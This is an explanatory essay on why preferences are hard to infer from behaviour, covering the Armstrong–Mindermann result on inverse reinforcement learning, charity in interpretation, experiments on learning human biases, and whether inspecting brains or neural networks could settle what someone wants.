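Mara's choices fit rival interpretations even if she never makes a mistake. If an interpreter allows for mistakes, even more interpretations fit, because an awkward choice could reflect either an odd preference or an error. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what someone does and infers a reward function. The function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the method to revealed preference in economics and distinguish two uses for it. Some engineers want a machine to copy an expert, such as a good driver, and don't mind whether the inferred reward matches what the expert wanted. Others want to know what the person prefers.

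Both groups need a behavioral model, an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The strictest is that people always do whatever best achieves what they want. A looser one, Boltzmann rationality, is that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But many human mistakes are systematic, so it would be useful to infer both the wants and the mistakes from behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether favoring simple explanations makes this possible.

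### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the rule, with all its biases and errors, that turns what the person wants into what they do. Its output is a policy π, which specifies the person's action in every situation:

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" supposes that an AI already knows a person's policy π and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't teach it anything. Its task is to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behavior. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

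Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

Suppose a canteen customer called Otto always takes fruit, whichever dish comes first. By the theorem, we can say that Otto loves fruit, hates it, or cares only about the weather, as long as we add a planner that makes him take fruit regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs like this for any policy. They call them degenerate, because each one just restates the policy in the vocabulary of wants. For Otto they are:

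| Planner | Reward for fruit | Reward for cake | What an AI maximizing the reward would serve him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent: takes fruit whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

The greedy pair seems sensible for Otto only because he hasn't made a mistake yet. Suppose his policy also includes putting salt in his coffee whenever someone has swapped the salt and sugar jars. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does, so it implies that he wants salty coffee on exactly those days.

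### Why the degenerate pairs are short

A theorem that allows any planner is unsurprising, and the usual remedy is to favor simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue in two steps that the degenerate pairs are simple.

First, anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward. That takes one short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy:

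K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits

Second, anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it. For the greedy pair, the program gives a reward of 1 to the action in the policy and 0 to everything else, then adds a planner that picks the highest number. In most programming languages this planner is a short loop. So:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits

Together, the two inequalities imply that the degenerate pairs are at most a few bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. A sensible account of Otto can therefore be at most those few bits simpler than the degenerate pairs.

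A similar trick reverses any pair, including the sensible one. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. If we give it the reward −R, the two changes of sign cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

We can explain a person's behavior by assuming that they pursue what they want with ordinary human failings, or that they want the exact opposite and fail at nearly everything. The second explanation takes only a few more bits to describe than the first.

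Those few bits could still matter. If each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But either explanation could have the shorter program. Suppose one programmer writes a planner that maximizes rewards and another writes one that minimizes costs. If we relabel the costs as rewards, the second program is the reversed pair. We can't tell from a program's length which numbers stand for things the person wants.

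Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favor general relativity over the angel theory, but the choice between them doesn't affect our predictions. The choice does matter for preferences, because an AI that maximizes R will act very differently from one that maximizes −R.

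### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, so simplicity counts against it. They give several arguments but no proof. One argument is that human biases are intricate. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to get every such detail right.

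By itself, this shows little, because the policy already contains those details. The sensible pair is longer than the policy only if splitting the policy into wants and errors takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people disagree about what counts as an error. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. To state one split, we therefore have to specify whose judgment it follows.

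Using Otto's own judgments about his mistakes still requires extra information. The policy includes everything he would say about them, and "Believe what he says about himself" is a short instruction. But what people say about their own values can vary with the order of the questions, so the instruction also has to specify which conversation to believe.

A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained, in a report published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, that the submitted version assumed this extra complexity without justifying it and put no upper limit on the constant that stands for "a few bits". Armstrong and Mindermann replied, and the reviewer found their explanation convincing. The version described here presents the claim as a conjecture.

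| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits any policy, given some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair | Proved for any language in which the conversions cost at most c bits |
| (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R) | Proved on the same condition |
| In reasonable programming languages, c is small | Argued from how short the conversions are |
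| The sensible pair is much longer than the shortest | Conjectured |

If the conjecture is false, simplicity no longer counts heavily against the sensible pair, but it still doesn't pick that pair out. Steiner's competence score, which subtracts complexity from predictive usefulness, has the same problem because all these pairs predict equally well. He therefore has to rely mainly on his restriction to "agent-shaped" models to exclude the bad pairs.

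The condition about languages matters because someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes this dependence as the main limitation of the standard theory of simplicity, since one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. A less artificial language might have short words for wanting, forgetting and giving in to temptation. Sensible accounts of people would then be shorter, but only because the designer had put folk psychology into the language.

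Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, we can still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

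### The cost of a wrong guess

An AI that doesn't know the reward function can't do much to limit how badly it might perform under the worst possible one, as Armstrong and Mindermann show using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best achievable. If M is the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function, then every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward function.

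The proof starts with the policy π′ and the reward R for which the regret is M, so the best policy under R beats π′ by M. If the AI's own policy falls short of the best policy by x under R, it beats π′ by M − x. Under −R, every score changes sign, so π′ beats the AI's policy by M − x. Since x and M − x add up to M, one of them is at least M/2, so the AI's policy has regret of at least M/2 under R or −R.

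Suppose an AI must serve Otto either fruit or another dish, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the AI serves a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An AI that always serves fruit could therefore have a regret of 2. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its worst expected regret is 1, half the maximum, and the theorem shows that it can't do better.

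The bound assumes that the AI can't rule out any reward function in the permitted range, so the proof would no longer apply if the AI had good reason to think that Otto doesn't hate everything he appears to like. The bound also concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is. The NeurIPS reviewer thought the bound added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize the failure of simplicity instead.

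### Charity as a normative assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. No amount of observation can replace these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree.

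An interpretationist can accept the theorems and still deny that they give us reason to doubt what people prefer. For Davidson and Lewis, charity is one of the standards that determine what a person prefers. On their view, the reversed account of Otto is a bad interpretation and therefore can't be true of him, so it isn't a hypothesis about his hidden wants that we have failed to rule out. A mentalist has a harder time, because if preferences are inner states, Otto might really hate fruit and fail at everything, and in applying charity we would only be guessing that he doesn't.

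Charity excludes the degenerate pairs if it means more than ascribing few mistakes. The greedy pair ascribes no mistakes, so an interpreter who only counted errors would choose it. Lewis's principles of humanity count against the greedy pair because it ascribes to Otto a basic desire for salty coffee on the days when someone has swapped the jars. The anti-greedy pair ascribes no rationality to him, and the indifferent pair ascribes no preferences that could explain his behavior.

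The principles also settle some more realistic cases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows people would guess that the student underestimated the work. But a program that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

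The principle of charity helps less when both explanations are ordinary. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, some of them take the $100. Such a person may want the larger sum and give in to temptation, or she may want the money now and have made her earlier plan without considering how waiting would feel. Both accounts can predict everything she does, and neither makes her strange. But a helpful AI should keep the money out of her reach until the thirty-first day under the first account and not under the second. If she asks for this in advance, her request doesn't show which account is right, because both already include her earlier preference for waiting.

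Observing more behavior breaks some apparent ties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win and thinks her hand is probably better, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing and thinks his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is reasonable under either. We could distinguish them by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards. The woman with the $100 is a harder case because we already know what she would do in every situation, and the accounts differ only in which of her choices count as mistakes.

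A reader's comment on Armstrong's essay shows that the same kind of reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions. An AI might infer that a man drinks coffee by mistake, because he would rather not need it to wake up. It might also infer that he avoids heroin by mistake, because once he had tried it, he would act like someone who wanted it. Most people would accept the first inference more readily than the second, but they would be relying on a view about which influences distort what a person wants, and that view is clearer for heroin than for coffee.

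So charity removes the absurd interpretations and leaves several admissible ones, which no other interpretation beats on fit, simplicity and charity together. For an interpretationist, there may be no further fact about which of these is correct. In the comments on Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader doubts that any model of human mistakes is best independently of our own judgment. Shah replies that he assumes there is a best model, but not that it is independent of our judgment. This is close to what an interpretationist would say.

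One proposal in the same discussion is to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go and treat everything else they do as possibly mistaken. Shah thinks this is better than most such models but points out that it could be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about their values. The person who proposed this agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

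### More data and better predictions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, states the difficulty without any theorems about complexity. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes that we have unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls the problem easy because these assumptions remove every practical obstacle, but he says it is still wide open.

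In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which behavior to discard. He therefore thinks the model of errors is "the main affair" rather than a refinement to add later. He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined, which is roughly what someone who accepts indeterminacy would expect.

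Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner from data. They simulated people moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisier version. A neural network had to learn both how they planned and what they wanted. The researchers had programmed the true rewards, so they could test the inferred ones by planning with them and measuring what share of the available true reward the resulting plan collected.

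The results for the simulated person who planned perfectly were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly on new grids | True reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Start with a nearly optimal planner, then learn both together | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Assume an exact, nearly optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted the person's actions best was nearly useless for inferring what the person wanted, while the method that predicted them worst was the most useful. Predictive accuracy is a rough measure here, since several actions are often equally good, but the experiment shows that the problem occurs in practice. When the network learned from scratch, nothing in its training favored a planner that pursues rewards over one that uses them in some other way. Starting the network near optimal planning supplied the missing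 normative assumption.

That assumption was also fragile when made exact. When the simulated person's choices were noisy, the exact planner collected only 8.7% of the reward, whereas the network that started near optimality and then adapted collected 91.3%. Averaged over all 12 simulated people, assuming perfect planning in the network gave 67.0%, assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%, and the adaptive method gave 86.4%. A method that first learned the person's behavior from 7,000 tasks with known rewards gave 89.5%.

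*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone can't determine what people want, and proposes using known rewards as well. Researchers would collect behavior on tasks where someone can supply the reward, then train a model to predict the reward from the behavior. The supplied rewards act as a normative assumption. If the person who supplies them considers taking the $100 on the thirtieth day a lapse, the model will learn to treat it as one too.

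Recent work also assumes less about how well people already choose. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning to get what they want. They assume either that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero or that their behavior approaches Boltzmann rationality. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences or show that no guarantee is possible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies how rational people are assumed to be from one comparison of a chatbot's responses to another.

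A bias that never fades is harder to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees what a person chooses but not how the choices turn out. Suppose a canteen's fruit is good on 80% of days and its cake on 40%. A customer recognizes 90% of good dishes but also mistakes half of the bad ones for good, so to her, fruit seems good 82% of the time and cake 66%. She will behave exactly like an unbiased customer at a canteen where those are the true figures. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only choices can never tell two such people apart, however long they watch. In simulations, statistical classifiers did no better than chance.

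In this example, the bias doesn't change which dish seems better. It would only do so if the customer mistook bad dishes for good ones more often than she recognized good ones. The result also depends on the observer not knowing the canteen, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even for an AI that knows everything about the environment.

Biechy and colleagues show that a test can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from an option they already believe in. An observer arranges a run of failures, and an unbiased person gives up on the option while a biased one persists. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart reliably. They have not tried the test on people, who would probably lose patience, and it works only if the person fits one of the assumed models. For example, someone who fits neither model might persist because they correctly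 believe that the failures are bad luck.

### Models that are almost right

Nobody can write down a perfect planner, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Even with a correct planner, more than one reward can fit the same behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, for one standard model of noisy choice, behavior determines the reward except for a change called potential shaping, however much data there is.

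As an example of potential shaping, suppose a person values a reward one step in the future at 90% of the same reward now. We then add a reward of 90 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. At entry, the penalty is worth −90, so the two cancel and the person behaves as before. The addition is harmless as long as everyone uses the 90% figure. But if the person really discounts at 95%, each visit lowers the total value by 5, and an AI that used the altered reward would steer them away from the corridor. Multiplying both numbers by 1,000 would increase that loss to 5,000, still without changing the behavior of someone who discounts at 90%.

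In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the behavioral model still leave an AI with a reward that recommends exactly the right behavior. An AI that assumes people choose perfectly is sure to learn such a reward only if they do. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality will learn one as long as people take the best action more often than any other and have some chance of taking each. Under either assumption, the AI must also have the right discount rate and be right about what actions lead to. They supposed at the time that a small error in either of these would do only a little damage.

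Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the assumed model of behavior can make the inferred reward function very wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in reverse order. At 0.5, the two are almost unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. The same is true of errors about what actions lead to. But assuming the wrong amount of random noise in the Boltzmann model does no harm on this measure.

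They also prove that for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, very similar policies can come from nearly opposite rewards. One reason is that their measure of the distance between rewards ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who takes fruit 51% of the time and someone who takes it 49% of the time behave almost identically, but on a Boltzmann model one slightly prefers fruit and the other slightly prefers cake, which the measure treats as a complete reversal. If nothing else depends on the choice, serving either person the wrong dish leaves them only slightly worse off.

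These theorems concern what an AI can guarantee across all possible reward functions, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the range of reward functions could avoid some of the worst results, as long as the right one stays in the range. Charity gives a reason to exclude many of the troublesome ones, since hardly anyone strongly wants to enter a corridor and dislikes leaving it almost as much. Charity helps less with errors that produce ordinary preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travelers' wants from their routes, warns that a model that leaves something out can misrepresent people's beliefs and constraints as rewards. If drivers avoid a road because they have never heard of it, the model may represent them as disliking it, and charity gives no reason to rule that out because disliking a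 road is a reasonable preference.

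## Would looking inside the head settle what someone prefers?

If researchers could examine a driver's memory, they could tell whether she avoids a road because she dislikes it or because she has never heard of it. Mentalists hope to identify preferences in a similar way. Many interpretations may fit a person's choices, but only one describes their causes, and evidence about those causes could show which one it is.

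### Preferences as causes

Dietrich and List defended mentalism in reply to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who had argued for a "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent. Dietrich and List answer that the evidence available to any science can change. The Higgs boson was purely theoretical until physicists had instruments that could detect it, and economists may likewise come to use verbal reports, physiological measurements and brain data. Linguists already infer hidden structure from behavior. For example, children learning to speak hardly ever make certain mistakes that trial and error would produce, which suggests some innate capacity for processing language.

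Dietrich and List compare theories that predict the same choices using a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. A paramorphic model gets only the choices right, while a homeomorphic model also gets the underlying processes right. For example, "Mara takes fruit 96% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it doesn't" is paramorphic. "She prefers fruit and feels a pull toward the first dish" is homeomorphic only if something in her corresponds to the preference and something else to the pull. Dietrich and List expect the differences between such theories to show up eventually, in what people honestly report about themselves or in how they choose in new situations.

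Thoma doubts that the preferences in economic models are inner states that anyone could find. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for a meeting on the second day. As with Mara's fruit and cake, a model has to describe the options in more detail to avoid representing her as indifferent. The descriptions might have to include the caffeine, the meeting, how much coffee is left, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

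People usually explain their choices by simpler attitudes, such as a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Thoma sees no reason to think that weighing these attitudes creates a further mental state, a preference for this tea on this morning before this meeting. The weighing may just lead to a choice. Models that only summarize behavior also work for rats and pigeons.

If Thoma is right, a search of a person's brain for the economist's ranking might find nothing, but the person's liking for coffee could still be there. The dispute about Mara is over simple attitudes like this, such as whether she likes fruit and whether she cares which dish comes first. Evidence about mechanism could bear on these questions even if economists should use the word "preference" only for patterns in choice.

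### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse as well as a person just by searching a list. Its programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

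A lookup table that imitated Mara would need an entry for every sequence of counters she might meet. With two possible arrangements at each lunch, 100 lunches require about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries, each either "fruit" or "cake". Suppose the programmers somehow filled in every entry with what Mara would choose. If preferences depended on behavior alone, the table would prefer fruit whenever she did, but most people would say the table doesn't want anything.

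Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, so it survives the objection that nobody could build a table large enough to imitate a whole life. Interpretationists might instead accept that the machine has preferences, arguing that anything that asked for fruit, crossed the street for it and complained when it ran out would be well described as wanting fruit. Or they might count inner organization as part of the evidence, as Lewis did. When Mara learns that the fruit is a week old, this one change in her beliefs alters many of her choices at once, because the same desire for fresh fruit affects all of them. The table's entries are independent of each other, and no part of the table is a desire for fruit.

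An interpretationist can use that last reply to deny that the table has preferences, but not if, like Davidson, they restrict the interpreter to behavior. Block's machine is a reason to look at mechanism when deciding whether something has preferences at all. It doesn't follow that mechanism will decide between two readings of Mara, because she isn't a lookup table on either reading.

### The monk who wants nothing

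In *What are degrees of belief?*, Eriksson and Hájek (2007) describe a Zen monk whose beliefs don't show up in his preferences. He believes that the mountain he is looking at is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent among all things, so he has no preference between a bet on Everest and a bet on K2. Eriksson and Hájek argue that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account can define degrees of belief in terms of preferences.

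One can see the difficulty in a formula that goes back to Ramsey. Suppose a bet pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise. The strength of someone's belief in p is then

P(p) = [U(bet) − U($0)] / [U($1) − U($0)]

If she values the bet two thirds of the way from $0 to $1, she believes p to degree 2/3. For the monk every outcome has the same utility, so the formula gives 0/0.

Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, agrees that a person's actual preferences don't always determine their beliefs, but he doubts that many philosophers ever thought they did. He also doesn't think it would help to declare the monk impossible, because even people with ordinary preferences can fit more than one set of beliefs, as Karla does with the snow. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have had essentially the same experiences but hold different beliefs. Suppose Zee is 90% sure that the mountain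 is Everest and Zed is 60% sure. Lewis's test of what they would do after learning something new can't distinguish them, because they would remain indifferent whatever they learned. Charity can't distinguish them either, because they have led the same kind of life.

Elliott's solution is to ask what each monk would prefer if his desires changed but his beliefs didn't. Suppose both came to value fruit at 1, soup at 0.9 and cake at 0, and had to choose between soup and a voucher for fruit if the mountain is Everest and cake if it isn't. The voucher is worth 0.9 to Zee, who is indifferent, and 0.6 to Zed, who takes the soup. The difference in their beliefs is therefore a difference in what they would prefer if they had other desires.

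To use this test, an interpreter has to know what would count as changing a monk's desires without changing his beliefs. Elliott uses a semi-transparent robot called Robo to show how evidence from inside the head could help. Robo's head has two compartments, labeled "bel" and "des". Each can be in many states, and together they determine what Robo prefers. The interpreter holds bel in one state, puts des through all of its states, and records the resulting preferences. Elliott argues that in any decision theory much like expected utility theory, two different sets of beliefs will produce different collections of preferences. Each state of bel then has only one interpretation, and the same procedure works for des.

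Other interpretationists might say there is no fact about which monk is more confident. Hájek and Smithson, in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, start from a version of interpretationism on which a person's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that best rationalize their behavioral dispositions. If several probability functions do this equally well, their degrees of belief are indeterminate. That is hard to accept in the case of Zee and Zed, because they would bet differently if they cared about winning.

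### Behavioral and physical interpretation

Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl. No one will ever know that much about a real person, but engineers come much closer with an artificial neural network. Chalmers (2025) uses this to update the older debate in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He classes Davidson's project as behavioral interpretation, because Davidson's interpreter works only from behavior, and places Quine and Dennett in the same tradition. He classes Lewis's project as physical interpretation, in which internal mechanisms can be part of the evidence. Chalmers adds computational interpretation, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

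What Chalmers calls propositional interpretability aims to describe a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Researchers who find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system still don't know whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as a goal. Chalmers proposes trying to build a thought logger, a program that lists a system's main attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

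Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. One method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some fact from a network's internal activity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever showing it a board. Using probes, the researchers could then determine from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when researchers altered the activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the model made moves that fit the altered board.

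The researchers had to know what was on the board to train those probes. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. A probe for Mara's wish for fruit would need examples labeled with whether she wanted fruit at the time. Someone labeling the 30 lunches at which she took cake from the front of the counter would first have to decide whether those choices were mistakes.

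Theories of what inner states represent face a related problem. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as a cell that fires at the sight of edges represents edges. This works less well for desires, since people often want things that aren't there. On other theories, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. One classic principle is that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers observes that theories based on use often leave what a state represents partly indeterminate. An interpreter who relies on the classic principle has to work out beliefs and desires together, as Davidson and Lewis did, even if the interpreter can see the whole mechanism.

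### What behavior adds

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current tools for examining a network's mechanisms can't identify beliefs and desires without extensive evidence about behavior. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, or treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A cook who doesn't believe 200 people will come might still prepare 200 meals, because running out would be worse than having leftovers. An observer can tell belief from acceptance by changing the evidence or the stakes, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with the stakes. They think existing probes are too coarse to make this distinction. A probe for what a model takes to be true might also be detecting what experts widely believe, because the same sentences would usually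 get both labels.

They support the argument with an example from neuroscience. When some weakly electric fish meet, they adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other's ability to locate objects. Scientists first studied this by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realized only when they observed the fish hunting that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

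Friedman and Duede recommend studying how language models behave when researchers vary the prompts, available tools and conversation history. They don't reject work on mechanisms, and allow that someone may find a way to design the right data for a probe. Their argument concerns how to find out what a system believes or wants, so a mentalist could accept all of it, just as a doctor can need symptoms to diagnose a disease without thinking that the disease consists of symptoms. Chalmers could accept much of it too, since he defines propositional interpretability as interpreting both mechanisms and behavior.

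Language models are a useful test because there is good evidence about what is inside them, but whether they have desires is unsettled. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the models have robust internal representations of the world. But they argue that a system also needs stable dispositions to act in order to have desires, and that this follows both from interpretationism and from the rival view that beliefs and desires are inner representations. A model meets this requirement if its outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of them. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive.

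### Two mechanisms for the same lunches

Inner evidence can separate systems that behave alike. Suppose that researchers could trace everything in Mara's brain that affects her lunches. They might find two signals, one favoring fruit by 4 to 1 and one favoring the first dish by 6 to 1, which combine to produce her choice. Or they might find a single setting for each arrangement of the counter. Both mechanisms produce the choices in her record. They would react differently if a rotten apple, at a lunch where fruit came first, halved the odds in favor of fruit from whichever signal or setting was active:

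| Chance that Mara takes fruit | Two signals | One setting per arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit first, before the rotten apple | 96% | 96% |
| Cake first, before the rotten apple | 40% | 40% |
| Fruit first, after the rotten apple | 92% | 92% |
| Cake first, after the rotten apple | 25% | 40% |

The difference in mechanism here also affects what Mara would do, so an interpreter who knew what she would choose in every possible situation could detect it without looking inside her head. Evidence from inside her head is still valuable because no one can observe all those choices.

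Suppose the researchers find two signals. Dietrich and List describe preferences as states that motivate action, and both signals do that. The researchers have found two causes of Mara's choices, but nothing in the wiring shows that she prefers fruit and that the counter's pull is an error. An interpreter can still count that pull as part of the reward or as part of the planner.

Other signs of desire might help. Friedman and Duede repeat the philosopher Schroeder's list of conditions, on which a system desires something if it meets enough of them. Someone who desires a thing typically acts to bring it about, but also takes pleasure in it, believes it is good, and notices information about it. If Mara enjoys fruit more than cake, thinks fruit is better and looks up when someone mentions it, but forgets which dish came first as soon as she sits down, the fruit signal meets many more of the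 conditions than the pull does. A mentalist would then have a good reason to call the fruit signal the preference and the pull an error. An interpretationist could use the same evidence, much of which is in what Mara says and does.

The list is less helpful for the person who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100 on the thirtieth day. The money in front of her holds her attention and would please her, and she acts to get it. She may also believe that waiting is better, and feel annoyed with herself afterward. Brain research might confirm that she has both a strong desire for the money now and a separate desire to keep to her plan, but that wouldn't show which one she should have followed by her own standards.

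### If the whole brain state leaves room

Charlie Steiner goes further in *Goodhart: Endgame*. He thinks several accounts of what a person values can all be acceptable models of the same physical system, and that we needn't treat them as competing guesses about a single true account. He argues that if even the exact state of his brain would leave room for different inferences about what he wants, then his feeling that he has one set of true values is a poor foundation for an AI that learns values. He says the choice between models should depend on how people want to be modeled.

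Steiner's claim about the brain depends on the condition that people can draw different inferences about wants from the same brain states. The strongest reply is that this may only seem possible because nobody yet has the theory that connects brain states with wants. Similarly, when people recognized water only by its look and taste, they could disagree about what it was, until chemists found out. Chalmers thinks that a complete theory of what gives mental states their content, together with complete knowledge of an AI system and its environment, ought to determine the system's attitudes, but he regards it as an open question whether such a theory is possible. Elliott's robot strengthens the reply because it is a physical system whose inner states, Elliott argues, have only one interpretation. Whether a brain's states allow several interpretations would then depend on how brains work, so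 no general argument could settle it in advance.

But Robo's designers can tell his interpreter which decision theory he follows and that he is working exactly as they intended, which nobody can do for a person. If Robo took the first dish too often, they could look up whether they had meant him to. Elliott calls Robo's case the best possible one, and expects real human brains to fit any decision theory only approximately. Wherever a brain departs from the theory, an interpreter has to decide whether the departure is a malfunction or a sign that the theory was wrong about what the person wants.

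One could replace the designers with natural selection and say that a mechanism malfunctions when it fails to do what it evolved to do. This would give definite answers, but not always about what the person wants. Natural selection probably explains a craving for sugar better than it explains Mara's preference for fruit over cake, yet few people would conclude that she makes a mistake whenever she takes the fruit.

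The comparison with water also assumes that there is one thing to find. If one kind of brain state usually moved people to pursue something, made them pleased to get it, and matched what they said was good, researchers could reasonably identify that state with wanting. They could then recognize it even in someone like Lewis's atypical Karl, in whom it has unusual effects. If different mechanisms play these roles and often conflict, researchers could describe each one completely without learning which one the word "want" refers to. Lewis would say that some constraint on interpretation was still missing. Steiner would ask people which mechanism they want others to go by. Their answer would express another preference that needs interpreting, a circularity he accepts.

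## Can a learned reward model be wrong about preferences that exist only as the best interpretation?

Engineers who train chatbots have only records of people's comparisons, and they fit a reward model to these records. Fitting a reward model is a different task from interpreting a person. The model can therefore be wrong even if people's preferences are just what the best interpretation ascribes to them, a view that seems to leave nothing to check the model against.

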